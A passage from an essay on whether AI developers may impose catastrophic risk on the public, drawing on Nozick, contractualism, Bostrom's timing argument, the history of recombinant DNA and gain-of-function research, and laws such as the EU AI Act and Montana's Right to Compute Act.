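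Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first counts against the developer, who can decline to build, while the public can't avoid the risk. The second might help the developer if the benefits are large and widely shared. Reciprocity alone can't make it permissible to impose a risk, because two neighbors who each fill a garage with unstable explosives endanger each other equally, yet both should stop.

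### Paying for the danger

Nozick considers three policies toward a risky act. Society could prohibit it, permit it if the person who does it pays everyone harmed, or permit it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Compensating only the people harmed is the easiest policy to administer, but Nozick thinks it would be wrong for some acts even if victims were always compensated in full. Suppose somebody tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, which would fully make up for the injury. You would still spend the month afraid, as would everyone else he might attack, and under this policy he would owe nothing to the people he frightened but never hurt. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated.

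This argument depends on people actually being afraid. Nozick admits that the explanation would not be very deep if people who grew up amid frequent random assaults learned not to mind them. It also seems odd that a developer could escape the argument by persuading everyone not to be afraid.

Nozick's remarks on death bear more directly on AI. If no payment can make up for an injury, a rule that permits the act "provided the victim is compensated" in effect forbids it. Nozick calls risks of death the hardest case and suggests a way around the difficulty. The law could require a payment to the estate of anyone killed, and people could sell their rights to these payments to a company that buys many of them, so that they could enjoy the money while alive. Nozick doesn't think this fully compensates the people who die, but people might find it reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

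One might object that the argument would also forbid driving, since even careful drivers kill people whom nobody can compensate. Nozick's market in claims resolves this problem for driving, because heirs, courts and companies survive a road accident. None would survive the catastrophe in the test case, so the claims would be worthless even before it happened. Strict liability and compulsory insurance fail for the same reason.

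The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. The price assumed earlier for the training run was $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, a 1% chance would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion for 8 billion people, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Poorer people might accept less, but only because they need the money more, and that is an uncomfortable reason to pay them less.

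Nozick also asks whether the public must compensate someone it forbids to do something risky. He thinks it should compensate an epileptic who may not drive, since nearly everyone drives and losing the ability is a serious disadvantage. But he thinks a factory's neighbors owe its owner nothing for banning an efficient, very dangerous process. Nozick recognizes that this depends on how we classify actions, because playing Russian roulette is one way of "having fun" and the dangerous process is one way of "earning a living". A developer could likewise say that training the system is just a riskier way of doing research. Nozick therefore asks whether the ban leaves someone worse off than people normally are. By this test, a manufacturer who loses only the most profitable option and has other profitable ones is not disadvantaged, and neither is an AI company that can still sell safer models.

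### What each person could accept in advance

If nobody can compensate people for the risk afterward, the developer might try to justify it to them beforehand. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death, because each gains the freedom to pursue their own ends. Nozick objects that some children die from these risks before they have had any comparable benefit.

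Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is permissible only under principles that no one could reasonably reject. Whether aviation is permissible then depends on whether people object before or after they know who will be harmed. A person crushed by a falling plane has a much stronger objection to aviation than any passenger has to staying home. If that objection counts at full strength, aviation has to stop, along with other ordinary activities that sometimes kill bystanders.

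Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, instead judges a policy by each person's prospects in advance. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines this view as satisfying the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the policy's expected value for that person. Suppose a disease will kill 1 in 100 children, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 1 in 10,000. Vaccinating millions of children will almost certainly kill some of them, but it lowers each child's risk of death from 1% to 0.01%, so we can justify it to each child's parents.

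On this view, a developer who offers people nothing can't justify a 1% risk to them, since each person's claim to avoid it outweighs the company's interest in profit. But suppose the system would give one dying patient a 50% chance of a cure. The patient's claim is stronger than any single person's claim to avoid a 1% risk, and Frick's method does not add the smaller claims together, so the view apparently requires gambling 8 billion lives for the patient. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view has far-reaching implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes instead. That would protect the 8 billion, but it would also bring back the problem with aviation.

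*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds the criticism that if we justify risks only in advance, we can't explain why the victims of beneficial but risky practices should get compensation. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount people's objections by the *objective* risk, not by how unlikely the harm seems given what we know. This could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a finished system is already either safe or lethal, and the 1% only measures the developer's ignorance of which. The developer then can't discount anyone's objection to 1% of its strength, because if the system is lethal, every objection counts nearly in full.

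Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, sets a stricter condition. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only when the exposure is part of a fair social practice that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because a pedestrian put at risk by an ambulance today may need one tomorrow. The gamble for the dying patient fails it, because nearly everyone bears the risk and one person benefits.

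Hansson's condition is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as the practice. It seems fairer to count only the practice whose risks people are being asked to bear, here the building of systems that might kill everyone, than to count technological progress as a whole. Technological progress has benefited almost everyone, so any reckless experiment described as part of it would meet the condition. Under the narrower definition, a developer would have to show that building such systems helps the people it endangers, and that its benefits and dangers are shared fairly.

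### One permission, ten developers

A liberty is not a personal favor. If freedom of research or enterprise permits one developer to impose a 1% risk on everyone, it permits any other developer in the same position to do so too. Suppose ten of them use the permission and their risks are independent. Everyone survives only if all ten systems turn out to be safe, so the chance of catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

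If each of ten developers takes a new 1% risk every year for five years, the combined risk is about 39%. To keep the combined risk for a single year at 1%, each developer could impose only about 0.1%.

The risks may not be independent. Developers who use similar methods may all be right or all be wrong about safety, so if each poses a 1% risk, the total in the extreme case is still 1%. But the benefits don't multiply with the number of developers either, since a tenth system can't cure cancer if the first already has.

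A common objection to "what if everyone did that?" arguments is that they imply nobody may become a dentist, since we would starve if everyone did. The calculation for AI avoids this objection because it counts only the developers who are likely to use the permission, and ten is a plausible number for a profitable technology.

Nozick noticed the same pattern with smaller risks. Many acts may be harmless enough individually but too dangerous together. Banning all of them is stricter than necessary, because some could go ahead safely, but somebody has to choose which ones. A government could license one developer and refuse the other nine, which would hold the risk at 1%. The licensed developer would have a permission that the others lack, and could not claim it as a freedom that belongs to everyone. Equal liberty therefore rules out a general right to impose the risk but allows a single authorized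 project.

Some developers say that their rivals will build the dangerous system anyway. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Fletcher distinguishes between justifying an act and excusing it. In one of his cases, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, endangering pedestrians nearby. The court excused him, but on Fletcher's account an excuse leaves the victims' rights intact and gives nobody permission to do the same. Pressure from rivals might likewise make a developer less blameworthy without giving it a liberty to build. Joining the race would be justified only if it lowered the total danger, for instance by displacing a more reckless competitor.

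### When the people at risk stand to gain

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the people a developer endangers may also have an enormous amount to gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people already die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die eventually.

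Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left. He also supposes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds until *x* reaches about 97%. Even if success added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would still be 33%, and a 1% risk would be worth taking for about five extra months.

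Delay also leads to deaths on these assumptions. The test case's 80 million expected deaths equal about 470 days of ordinary deaths. If superintelligence would end those ordinary deaths as soon as it arrived, waiting two years to remove the 1% risk would lose more lives than it saved, though mostly those of people with fewer years left. With ten independent developers and a combined risk of 9.6%, a delay that removed the risk could last about twelve years before it lost more lives than it saved. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, while researchers can study the actual system.

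Superintelligence might also protect people from other disasters, such as engineered pandemics or war. If a system had a 1% chance of killing everyone but removed a separate 3% chance of extinction from other causes, everyone would be safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that, given these other dangers, accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. It adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

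These arguments seem to meet Hansson's demand that a practice benefit the people it endangers, if the benefits are real and reach everyone. They would also satisfy Frick's test for many people. But people differ in what they stand to gain, and Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Attitudes to risk also differ, and he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

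A good bet also doesn't amount to consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Bostrom's heart patient makes their own decision, but in the test case a company decides for 8 billion people, some of whom would say no. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström is 58 and should therefore gain more from an early launch than a younger person would, but he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

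The developer can fairly reply that if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a power station either. When people can't accept or refuse a danger individually, some collective procedure has to decide for everyone, including those who disagree. Bostrom says that his analysis does not imply particular policies, and he asks what timing would be best for the world's population, not what a company may do on its own authority. If he is right about the benefits, a government has a strong reason to authorize a project, perhaps by choosing one of the ten developers or by building the system itself. A developer who expects to save billions of lives can make a powerful argument to that government, but the expected benefit does not give the developer the authority to decide for everyone else.

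## Freedom of scientific inquiry and experiments that endanger outsiders

Scientists are used to choosing their own experiments. *Limiting science* (1978) says that molecular biology grew up "in an era of almost complete permissiveness", when its practitioners set their own priorities. AI developers who appeal to freedom of inquiry are asking for similar treatment. Whether they should get it depends on why scientists should be free, because a good reason to let people think and publish as they like may not justify letting them run experiments that could kill outsiders.

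The philosopher Wilholt (2012) complains that debates about freedom of scientific inquiry are stuck because the phrase makes some people think of Galileo and others of Josef Mengele, the Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz.

### Why scientists should be free

The oldest argument for freedom of inquiry is based on autonomy. People need knowledge to choose their goals sensibly and to pursue them, so anyone who stops them from seeking it makes them less free. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte inferred from this that humans have a right to investigate every possible object of thought, without limit.

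Wilholt thinks this argument does little to support freedom of research in modern science. It gives a reason not to hinder individuals who use their own powers to look for knowledge that matters to their freedom, but most scientists who claim freedom of research today work in a publicly funded collective enterprise. Their results may make everyone freer, but roads do too, and nobody demands a freedom to build roads. The argument also weakens when an experiment becomes dangerous, because an explosion could end the neighbors' autonomy in a way that mere thinking could not.

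A better argument starts from human fallibility. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so a society that wants knowledge should let many researchers try many approaches. Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, calls this the epistemological argument. It does cover physical experiments, since trying an approach usually means running one. Wilholt finds it most convincing for the choice of method and less so for the choice of question, because industrial laboratories often do innovative work on problems set by others.

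But on this argument, freedom is only a means to knowledge, so it can't be worth more to a society than the knowledge it helps to find. The argument also depends on scientists trying a variety of approaches. If there are 20 ways to study a disease, science loses little when a safety rule excludes the most dangerous one, but it would lose a lot if a rule prescribed a single approach.

Wilholt's political argument is that citizens need scientific knowledge to work out which policies serve their interests, and that a government that can control the findings can manipulate the voters who are supposed to control it. The mathematician Condorcet made this point in revolutionary France in 1792. A similar concern led the historian Friedrich Dahlmann to propose including freedom of science in a German list of basic rights in 1848, and German courts have since built up case law on this freedom.

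Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, gives the modern example of research on gun violence, which might show that open-carry laws reduce deaths or that they increase them. A government that could forbid the research could keep the answer it disliked out of the debate. This argument also applies to experiments, but it protects them against attempts to steer or suppress results. It gives little reason to oppose a rule that a laboratory must filter its air whatever it discovers.

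In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that scientists should not pursue research that would foreseeably harm people who are already badly off, such as some research into innate racial differences. Yet he opposes official bans, because people who already believe in such differences would conclude that the government was hiding an uncomfortable truth. Victor (2013), who summarizes this position in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, replies that informal pressure from other scientists would arouse the same suspicion, and that formal limits at least give vulnerable people some protection.

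Kitcher's worry about bans is serious when the danger lies in what people will believe, but much weaker when the danger is physical. Hardly anyone concludes that officials are afraid of a theory when the law requires a sealed laboratory for work on a deadly virus.

### An experiment as a step toward speech

American lawyers have tried to derive a right to experiment from the freedom to publish. According to *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science*, the US Supreme Court has never directly addressed whether the Constitution guarantees a right to conduct research. The best-known argument for such a right is in Robertson's *Scientist's Right to Research* (1978). The First Amendment protects scientific publication, and it must also protect writing and printing, since nobody could publish without them. Robertson reasons that it must then protect earlier stages, including the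 experiment, because a scientist who can't experiment has no results to publish.

Robertson compares scientists to reporters. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court said that press freedom could be "eviscerated" without some protection for seeking out the news. According to McDonald, legal scholars of the period were divided over whether the Court's decisions supported this kind of argument for research.

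Ram points out that if the Constitution protected experiments because they lead to publication, it would also protect baking a cake, provided the baker meant to write about it. The Supreme Court recognized this problem in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), when it upheld the government's refusal to let a man travel to Cuba to see conditions there. It observed that almost any restriction on action can be described as a restriction on the flow of information. Even in *Branzburg*, the reporters lost and had to identify their sources to grand juries. The Court added that reporters who steal documents or tap telephones can go to prison, however newsworthy the results.

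So a means to speech remains subject to laws against the harm it does. Part of Robertson's position may survive, because in Schauer's terms the First Amendment might still *cover* experiments even if it does not *protect* them from ordinary safety laws. A government that banned an experiment to prevent an embarrassing paper would then have to justify the ban.

Ram also rejects other scholars' argument that experiments are themselves a form of expression, like burning a flag. The Court has asked whether a person intends to convey a particular message and whether viewers are likely to understand it. A protester burning a flag usually passes this test, but a biologist alone with a dish of cells is trying to find something out, often with nobody watching.

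Ram's own proposal is that the First Amendment should protect science because it produces knowledge. She adapts a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. A restriction on research would be valid if it met four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to impose it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
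3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing the production of knowledge.
4. It restricts First Amendment freedoms no more than is essential to further that interest.

### Dangerous methods and forbidden knowledge

The third condition, the most important, separates rules about how scientists investigate from attempts to stop them finding something out. On Ram's view, a government may require flu researchers to use a secure laboratory because the virus might escape. It would have great difficulty banning the same research because terrorists might read the results. She allows two exceptions. The government may block research if the danger is grave enough for it to block publication, and a ban might also survive if the knowledge could only be used to do harm.

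There are good reasons to treat restrictions on dangerous experiments differently from restrictions on knowledge. When a virus leaks, the researchers' own activity causes the harm, whereas misuse of a paper depends on someone else's decision. Governments also have a long record of calling merely inconvenient ideas dangerous. Bans on whole lines of research are also hard to draft. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, some American states passed cloning laws so carelessly worded that, read literally, they outlawed having identical twins.

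The distinction between restricting a method and banning knowledge becomes less clear as the danger grows. If no laboratory is secure enough for an experiment, a rule about method prevents the discovery as surely as a ban on the knowledge would. Ram recognizes that a rule that closed off every alternative could raise constitutional concerns even if nobody meant to suppress anything. Because her test depends on the government's purpose, a legislature that fears both leaks and terrorists has an incentive to cite only leaks.

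Almost everyone now accepts some limits on how scientists may experiment on people. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine by deliberately trying to infect a child with smallpox. The vaccine worked and saved countless lives, but no review board would approve the experiment today. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, observes that review boards protect research subjects, but that no regulatory body had to vet research whose only effects would be on whole populations or humanity in the future. He proposes extending the principles behind review boards to protect everyone whom research might endanger.

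People living downwind of a laboratory usually can't refuse the risk of an experiment, as a volunteer in a drug trial can. An independent board could ask on their behalf how large the danger is and what the experiment is for.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes between unrelated organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether this might accidentally create a new disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, gave up an experiment with a cancer-causing virus after a colleague warned him. Three years later, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

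In February 1975 an international conference at Asilomar, California, concluded that most of the work could resume with precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited the most hazardous experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of containment. At the highest level, workers had to shower and change clothes on the way in and out. But the guidelines applied only to people with NIH grants, and the only penalty for breaking them was losing the grant.

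Scientists had made nearly all the decisions until July 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a moratorium on the two most hazardous classes of experiment that the guidelines still allowed. A citizens' committee recommended letting the research continue under the guidelines with extra safeguards, including a community representative on each institution's biohazards committee. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977.

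The wider push for legislation appalled many scientists. The president of Columbia University said the atmosphere reminded him of the Inquisition, and a lobbying campaign helped stall bills in Congress. The best reply to them is *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* by Berger, then a lawyer in the New York attorney general's office. Berger grants that only experts can estimate an experiment's risks, but he thinks the people who bear a risk, or their representatives, should decide how much of it to accept.

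Berger adds that biologists are poor judges of what the public will tolerate, because they get used to danger and compete hard for results. One witness told a New York hearing about a Harvard researcher who left radioactive flasks unwashed. Ants ate the contents and spread radioactivity through the building.

The feared epidemics never came. NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and Cambridge became one of the world's centers of biotechnology. An experiment that turns out to be safe may still have been worth delaying while nobody knew whether it was, so this outcome doesn't show that the alarm was foolish, as some people conclude. The episode is better evidence about how much harm caution does. Cambridge stopped a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and lasting damage to science is hard to find.

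### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

The next big dispute started with publication. In 2011 two teams, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ordinary H5N1 rarely infects humans, but by 2016 it had killed 52% of the 854 people with recorded cases. In *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) estimate that a pandemic with a similar death rate could kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, though they note that the laboratory strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets.

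An American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the papers, for fear that someone would misuse them. In 2012 it changed its mind, after the authors revised the papers and made a stronger case that the work would help public health, and both journals published them. The board could only advise, so the final decision belonged to the authors and editors. In 2005, when the board approved a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, the editor of *Science* said that he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

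The Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, who led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, that sending his paper to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology and required a license. Fouchier applied under protest and received one in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court, arguing that the export rules exempt basic scientific research. A district court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the exemption applied. The paper had been in print for three years by then, so the litigation did not suppress it, but it left European scientists unsure whether they need government permission to publish work of this kind.

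In the United States, attention moved from the papers to the experiments. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent is called "gain-of-function" research. In 2014 the federal government paused its funding for this research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. By then officials feared laboratory accidents as well as misuse. The advisory board reported in 2016 that some studies should not be done because their risks outweighed their benefits. The government issued new guidance on reviewing proposals in January 2017 and lifted the pause that December.

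The rules have changed twice since. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal money, along with proposals for legislation where the government lacked authority to act.

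American officials have mostly controlled this research by deciding whether to fund it. Ram thinks such funding decisions are probably constitutional, even though a general ban based on fear of misuse probably would not be. Funding gives the government a lot of control over biology. Berger noted in 1978 that most academic research on recombinant DNA depended entirely on federal grants, and he thought funding decisions restricted inquiry more than the proposed laws would have. Funding decisions give the government little control over an AI company that raises billions of dollars from investors. To stop a private training run, a government would probably need a law that applies to everyone.

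Evans and colleagues agree that governments often use claims about danger as an excuse for censorship, and they want safeguards that go beyond simple cost-benefit reasoning. But they find it implausible that scientific freedom should always take priority. They think that if a laboratory discovered an easy way to make something as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, a government could restrict the details to people who need them to develop defenses.

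### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are "handed", meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left glove differs from a right one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the reversed versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror life, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism and that it might spread through the environment without natural enemies. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

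Nobody could build a mirror bacterium at the time, and the authors thought it would take at least a decade. Their call had no legal force, and it left researchers free to work on individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make useful drugs.

The case fits Ram's distinction well. The scientists objected to an organism that might escape, and they published their reasons at length instead of trying to keep the subject quiet. But they expected anyone who wants to build the organism to show first that it is safe. People who sued to stop particle colliders that they thought might destroy the Earth likewise expected proof of safety first.

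AI developers have sometimes proposed similar restraint, but it is harder for them. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria abandoned a research goal, but no company had a product that depended on the work and no investors expected a return from it.

### Whether a training run is an experiment

*Constitutional restraints on the regulations of scientific speech and scientific research* (2009) argues that constitutional analysis should examine specific acts of speech and research rather than scientific research in general. This is good advice for AI, where "research" can mean anything from a proof on a whiteboard to a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

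A frontier training run, meaning one intended to produce a model at or beyond the current state of the art, is an experiment in the sense that the developer can't fully predict what the model will be able to do and has to test it to find out. The run is also a manufacturing process, because it produces the weights that the company will charge people to use. A drug trial is likewise both science and product development, and hardly anyone thinks its scientific side exempts it from safety rules.

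The arguments for scientific freedom apply only weakly to a large training run that endangers outsiders. Fichte's solitary inquirer has little in common with a company running a data center. The argument from fallibility is stronger, since developers learn from large runs, but it also depends on what other people can learn. If a company keeps its methods and results secret, nobody outside can check or build on them. Often a smaller and safer model would answer the scientific question just as well, and the company trains the larger one because customers will prefer it.

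The political argument may even favor the company's critics. Wilholt says it protects research from steering by governments "and similarly powerful actors", and a leading AI company could well be one. The argument therefore supports outside researchers who want to publish unflattering findings about a company's models, and it would also count against a government that outlawed tests of the AI systems it uses. Brown says in *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?* that democracies have good reasons to support a general right to inquiry, but that this right gives no blanket protection to all research, and that claiming it does not show that a particular project is worth pursuing.

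Under Ram's test, a government could probably require security against theft, limits on what a new model may connect to, and tests before the company's own staff use it. These rules resemble the containment levels of 1976, and they don't restrict what people may learn from a training run. A law against discovering how a training technique works would be much harder to defend. A complete ban on very large runs falls between the two. It would prevent some discoveries, but it would look more like a rule about method if its purpose was to stop the model itself from causing harm and researchers could still study smaller models.

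NIH assigned stricter containment to DNA experiments it thought were more hazardous, even though it couldn't be sure of the hazards. Berger notes that researchers often didn't know what a piece of inserted DNA would do, since finding out was the purpose of the experiment, and he calls the NIH guidelines educated guesswork. This precedent might answer the objection that nobody can choose the right level of containment for a model that doesn't exist yet.

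The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, partly out of respect for freedom of science. A company that trains a model to sell it can't use this exemption. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, although other EU laws still apply and tests in real-world conditions do not qualify.

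This second exemption seems to cover most training runs, but it is less clear whether it covers those of the largest models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will be met, which can happen before training ends. Providers must also assess and reduce the models' risks, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run.

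A model that never leaves the laboratory is a harder case. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for further research could therefore argue that the obligations did not apply yet, even if the model could already do harm or be stolen. A biologist storing an enhanced flu virus could not make that argument, because the laws on keeping dangerous pathogens apply whether or not anyone plans to sell them.

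## Economic liberty and property as grounds for building risky AI

A company that trains a model to sell it can draw little support from freedom of science. It can argue more simply that it owns the computers, that customers want the product, and that people in a free country do not need permission to run a business. Several philosophers have defended this kind of economic liberty, and Montana wrote a version of it into law in 2025.

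### What ownership permits

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, one of the strongest defenses of property, holds that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone who held it justly, and that a government may not take it away because it would prefer a different distribution. But Nozick defines ownership of a thing as the right to choose among a limited set of options for it, and other people's rights partly determine those limits. He writes that his property rights in his knife "allow me to leave it where I will, but not in your chest." So owning a data center doesn't establish a right to carry out a dangerous training run there. That depends on what rights outsiders have against risk, which Nozick himself found hard to settle.

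John Tomasi, in *Free Market Fairness* (2012), defends economic liberty as part of directing one's own life. One of his examples is a woman who works her way up to owning a dog-grooming shop. He thinks the shop can matter to her as much as religion matters to a believer, so the freedoms to own productive property and to make contracts belong among the basic liberties. He accepts that these freedoms can be limited, as freedom of speech can, to secure everyone's other basic liberties, all of which a catastrophe would end.

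John Rawls, the philosopher whose framework Tomasi adapts, included a right to personal property among the basic liberties but left out ownership of the means of production. He thought people need some personal property to be independent, but can develop a sense of justice and pursue their own idea of a good life without a right to own factories. Legislatures may therefore decide who owns factories, and on what terms, for ordinary policy reasons. The state may limit even liberty of conscience, one of Rawls's basic liberties, when there is a reasonable expectation of damage to public order, based on evidence that everyone can accept.

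The disagreement between Tomasi and Rawls matters for modest burdens, such as a license fee or a reporting rule. It matters much less when there is a serious risk of mass death, because even a basic liberty can be restricted to reduce that risk.

Friedrich Hayek's case for markets rests more on knowledge than on rights. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argues that no planner could gather everything that people know about their own circumstances. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why. This is a good reason to doubt that a ministry could pick the AI products worth building, but a poor reason to let a company decide how much danger to impose, because the price of computing does not include the risk to people outside the transaction.

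In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek says that banning certain poisons, or requiring precautions in their use, is "fully compatible with the preservation of competition". He also says that where factory smoke harms people who never agreed to bear it, something other than prices has to regulate it. He preferred general rules to official discretion, so he would probably have objected more to the government approving a model's customers one at a time than to a safety standard for every laboratory.

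### Economic liberty in court

American courts once protected economic liberty much more strongly than they do now. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours of work a week, because it interfered with freedom of contract. Even the majority agreed that a state may restrict contracts to protect health and safety, but it did not believe baking was dangerous enough to justify the limit. Two months earlier, the same Court had upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination.

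The Court abandoned this approach in 1937, when it upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*. Since then it has applied rational-basis review to ordinary economic laws, upholding a law if it has some conceivable rational connection to a legitimate aim. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Court considered an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. It admitted that the law might often be needless and wasteful, but suggested reasons the legislature might have had and upheld it. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* objects that under this test judges supply justifications that the legislature should have provided.

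A law against dangerous training runs would easily pass rational-basis review, so companies have a strong incentive to describe their work as speech. According to *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the largest legal obstacle to a system of government approval would probably come from the administrative rules that agencies must follow.

The European Union gives business freedom a more prominent place. Article 16 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The broadcaster in *Sky Österreich* (2013) had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football, but EU law required it to let other channels show short news extracts and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule and said that public authorities may limit the freedom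 to conduct a business in a broad range of ways in the public interest.

Article 16 does sometimes protect businesses. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the same court rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely, at its own expense, to catch copyright infringement. The court thought the order gave too much weight to copyright and too little to the provider's freedom and its customers' rights. A government trying to prevent mass death would find it much easier to justify a restriction.

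### Montana's right to compute

Opponents of AI regulation have tried to restore stricter review by statute. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, treats government restrictions on owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes" as infringing the rights to property and free expression. It requires such restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) notes that this is strict scrutiny, the test that American courts reserve for the most fundamental rights.

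The Act defines computational resources as any tools or infrastructure that facilitate any form of computation, data processing or storage, which would include both a pocket calculator and a data center full of AI chips. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
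- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- stopping nuisances that data centers create

The list does not include catastrophe, but it is not exhaustive, and few if any interests are more compelling than keeping people alive.

The Act's own safety requirement is weak. Anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control infrastructure such as a power plant or water system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, but only after the system is in use. A system counts as critical if it makes consequential decisions, or is a substantial factor in them, but the Act doesn't define "consequential". The Act also excludes chatbots whose terms of use forbid generating unlawful content. The duty falls on whoever uses the system, so it doesn't apply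 to a laboratory that only trains one.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of infrastructure and return control to humans within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan every year. Legislators removed both requirements. However, they also helped regulators by removing the draft's limit on compelling interests, which had to be "in public health or safety".

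### What "lawful purposes" leaves of the right

The words "for lawful purposes" could leave the Act with no effect, because it can be read to protect only computing that no other law forbids. If Montana banned training runs above a certain size, a larger run would be unlawful, and the state could argue that the Act had never protected it.

On a better reading, whether a purpose is lawful depends on what the computing is for. Using a computer to defraud people is unprotected because fraud is unlawful with or without a computer. A developer who trains a model to sell it has a lawful purpose, even if a new rule forbids the training. The Act supports this reading because its definition of "government actions" includes laws as well as permits and regulations, and testing laws would be pointless if any law could make a purpose unlawful.

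This reading gives the right some substance, but it also protects people who endanger others without meaning to. A laboratory that hopes to cure cancer has a lawful purpose, however dangerous its method. The state could still stop the laboratory, but it would have to show that doing so was "demonstrably necessary", which is difficult when the kind of disaster the state fears has not yet happened.

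The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had a simpler view. He told a committee that people would have "the right to do this thing, except for these things" that the law lists (Yellowstone Public Radio, 2025). Specificationists think all rights work like this. But the Act relies mainly on a general test, so courts will have to work out most of the exceptions.

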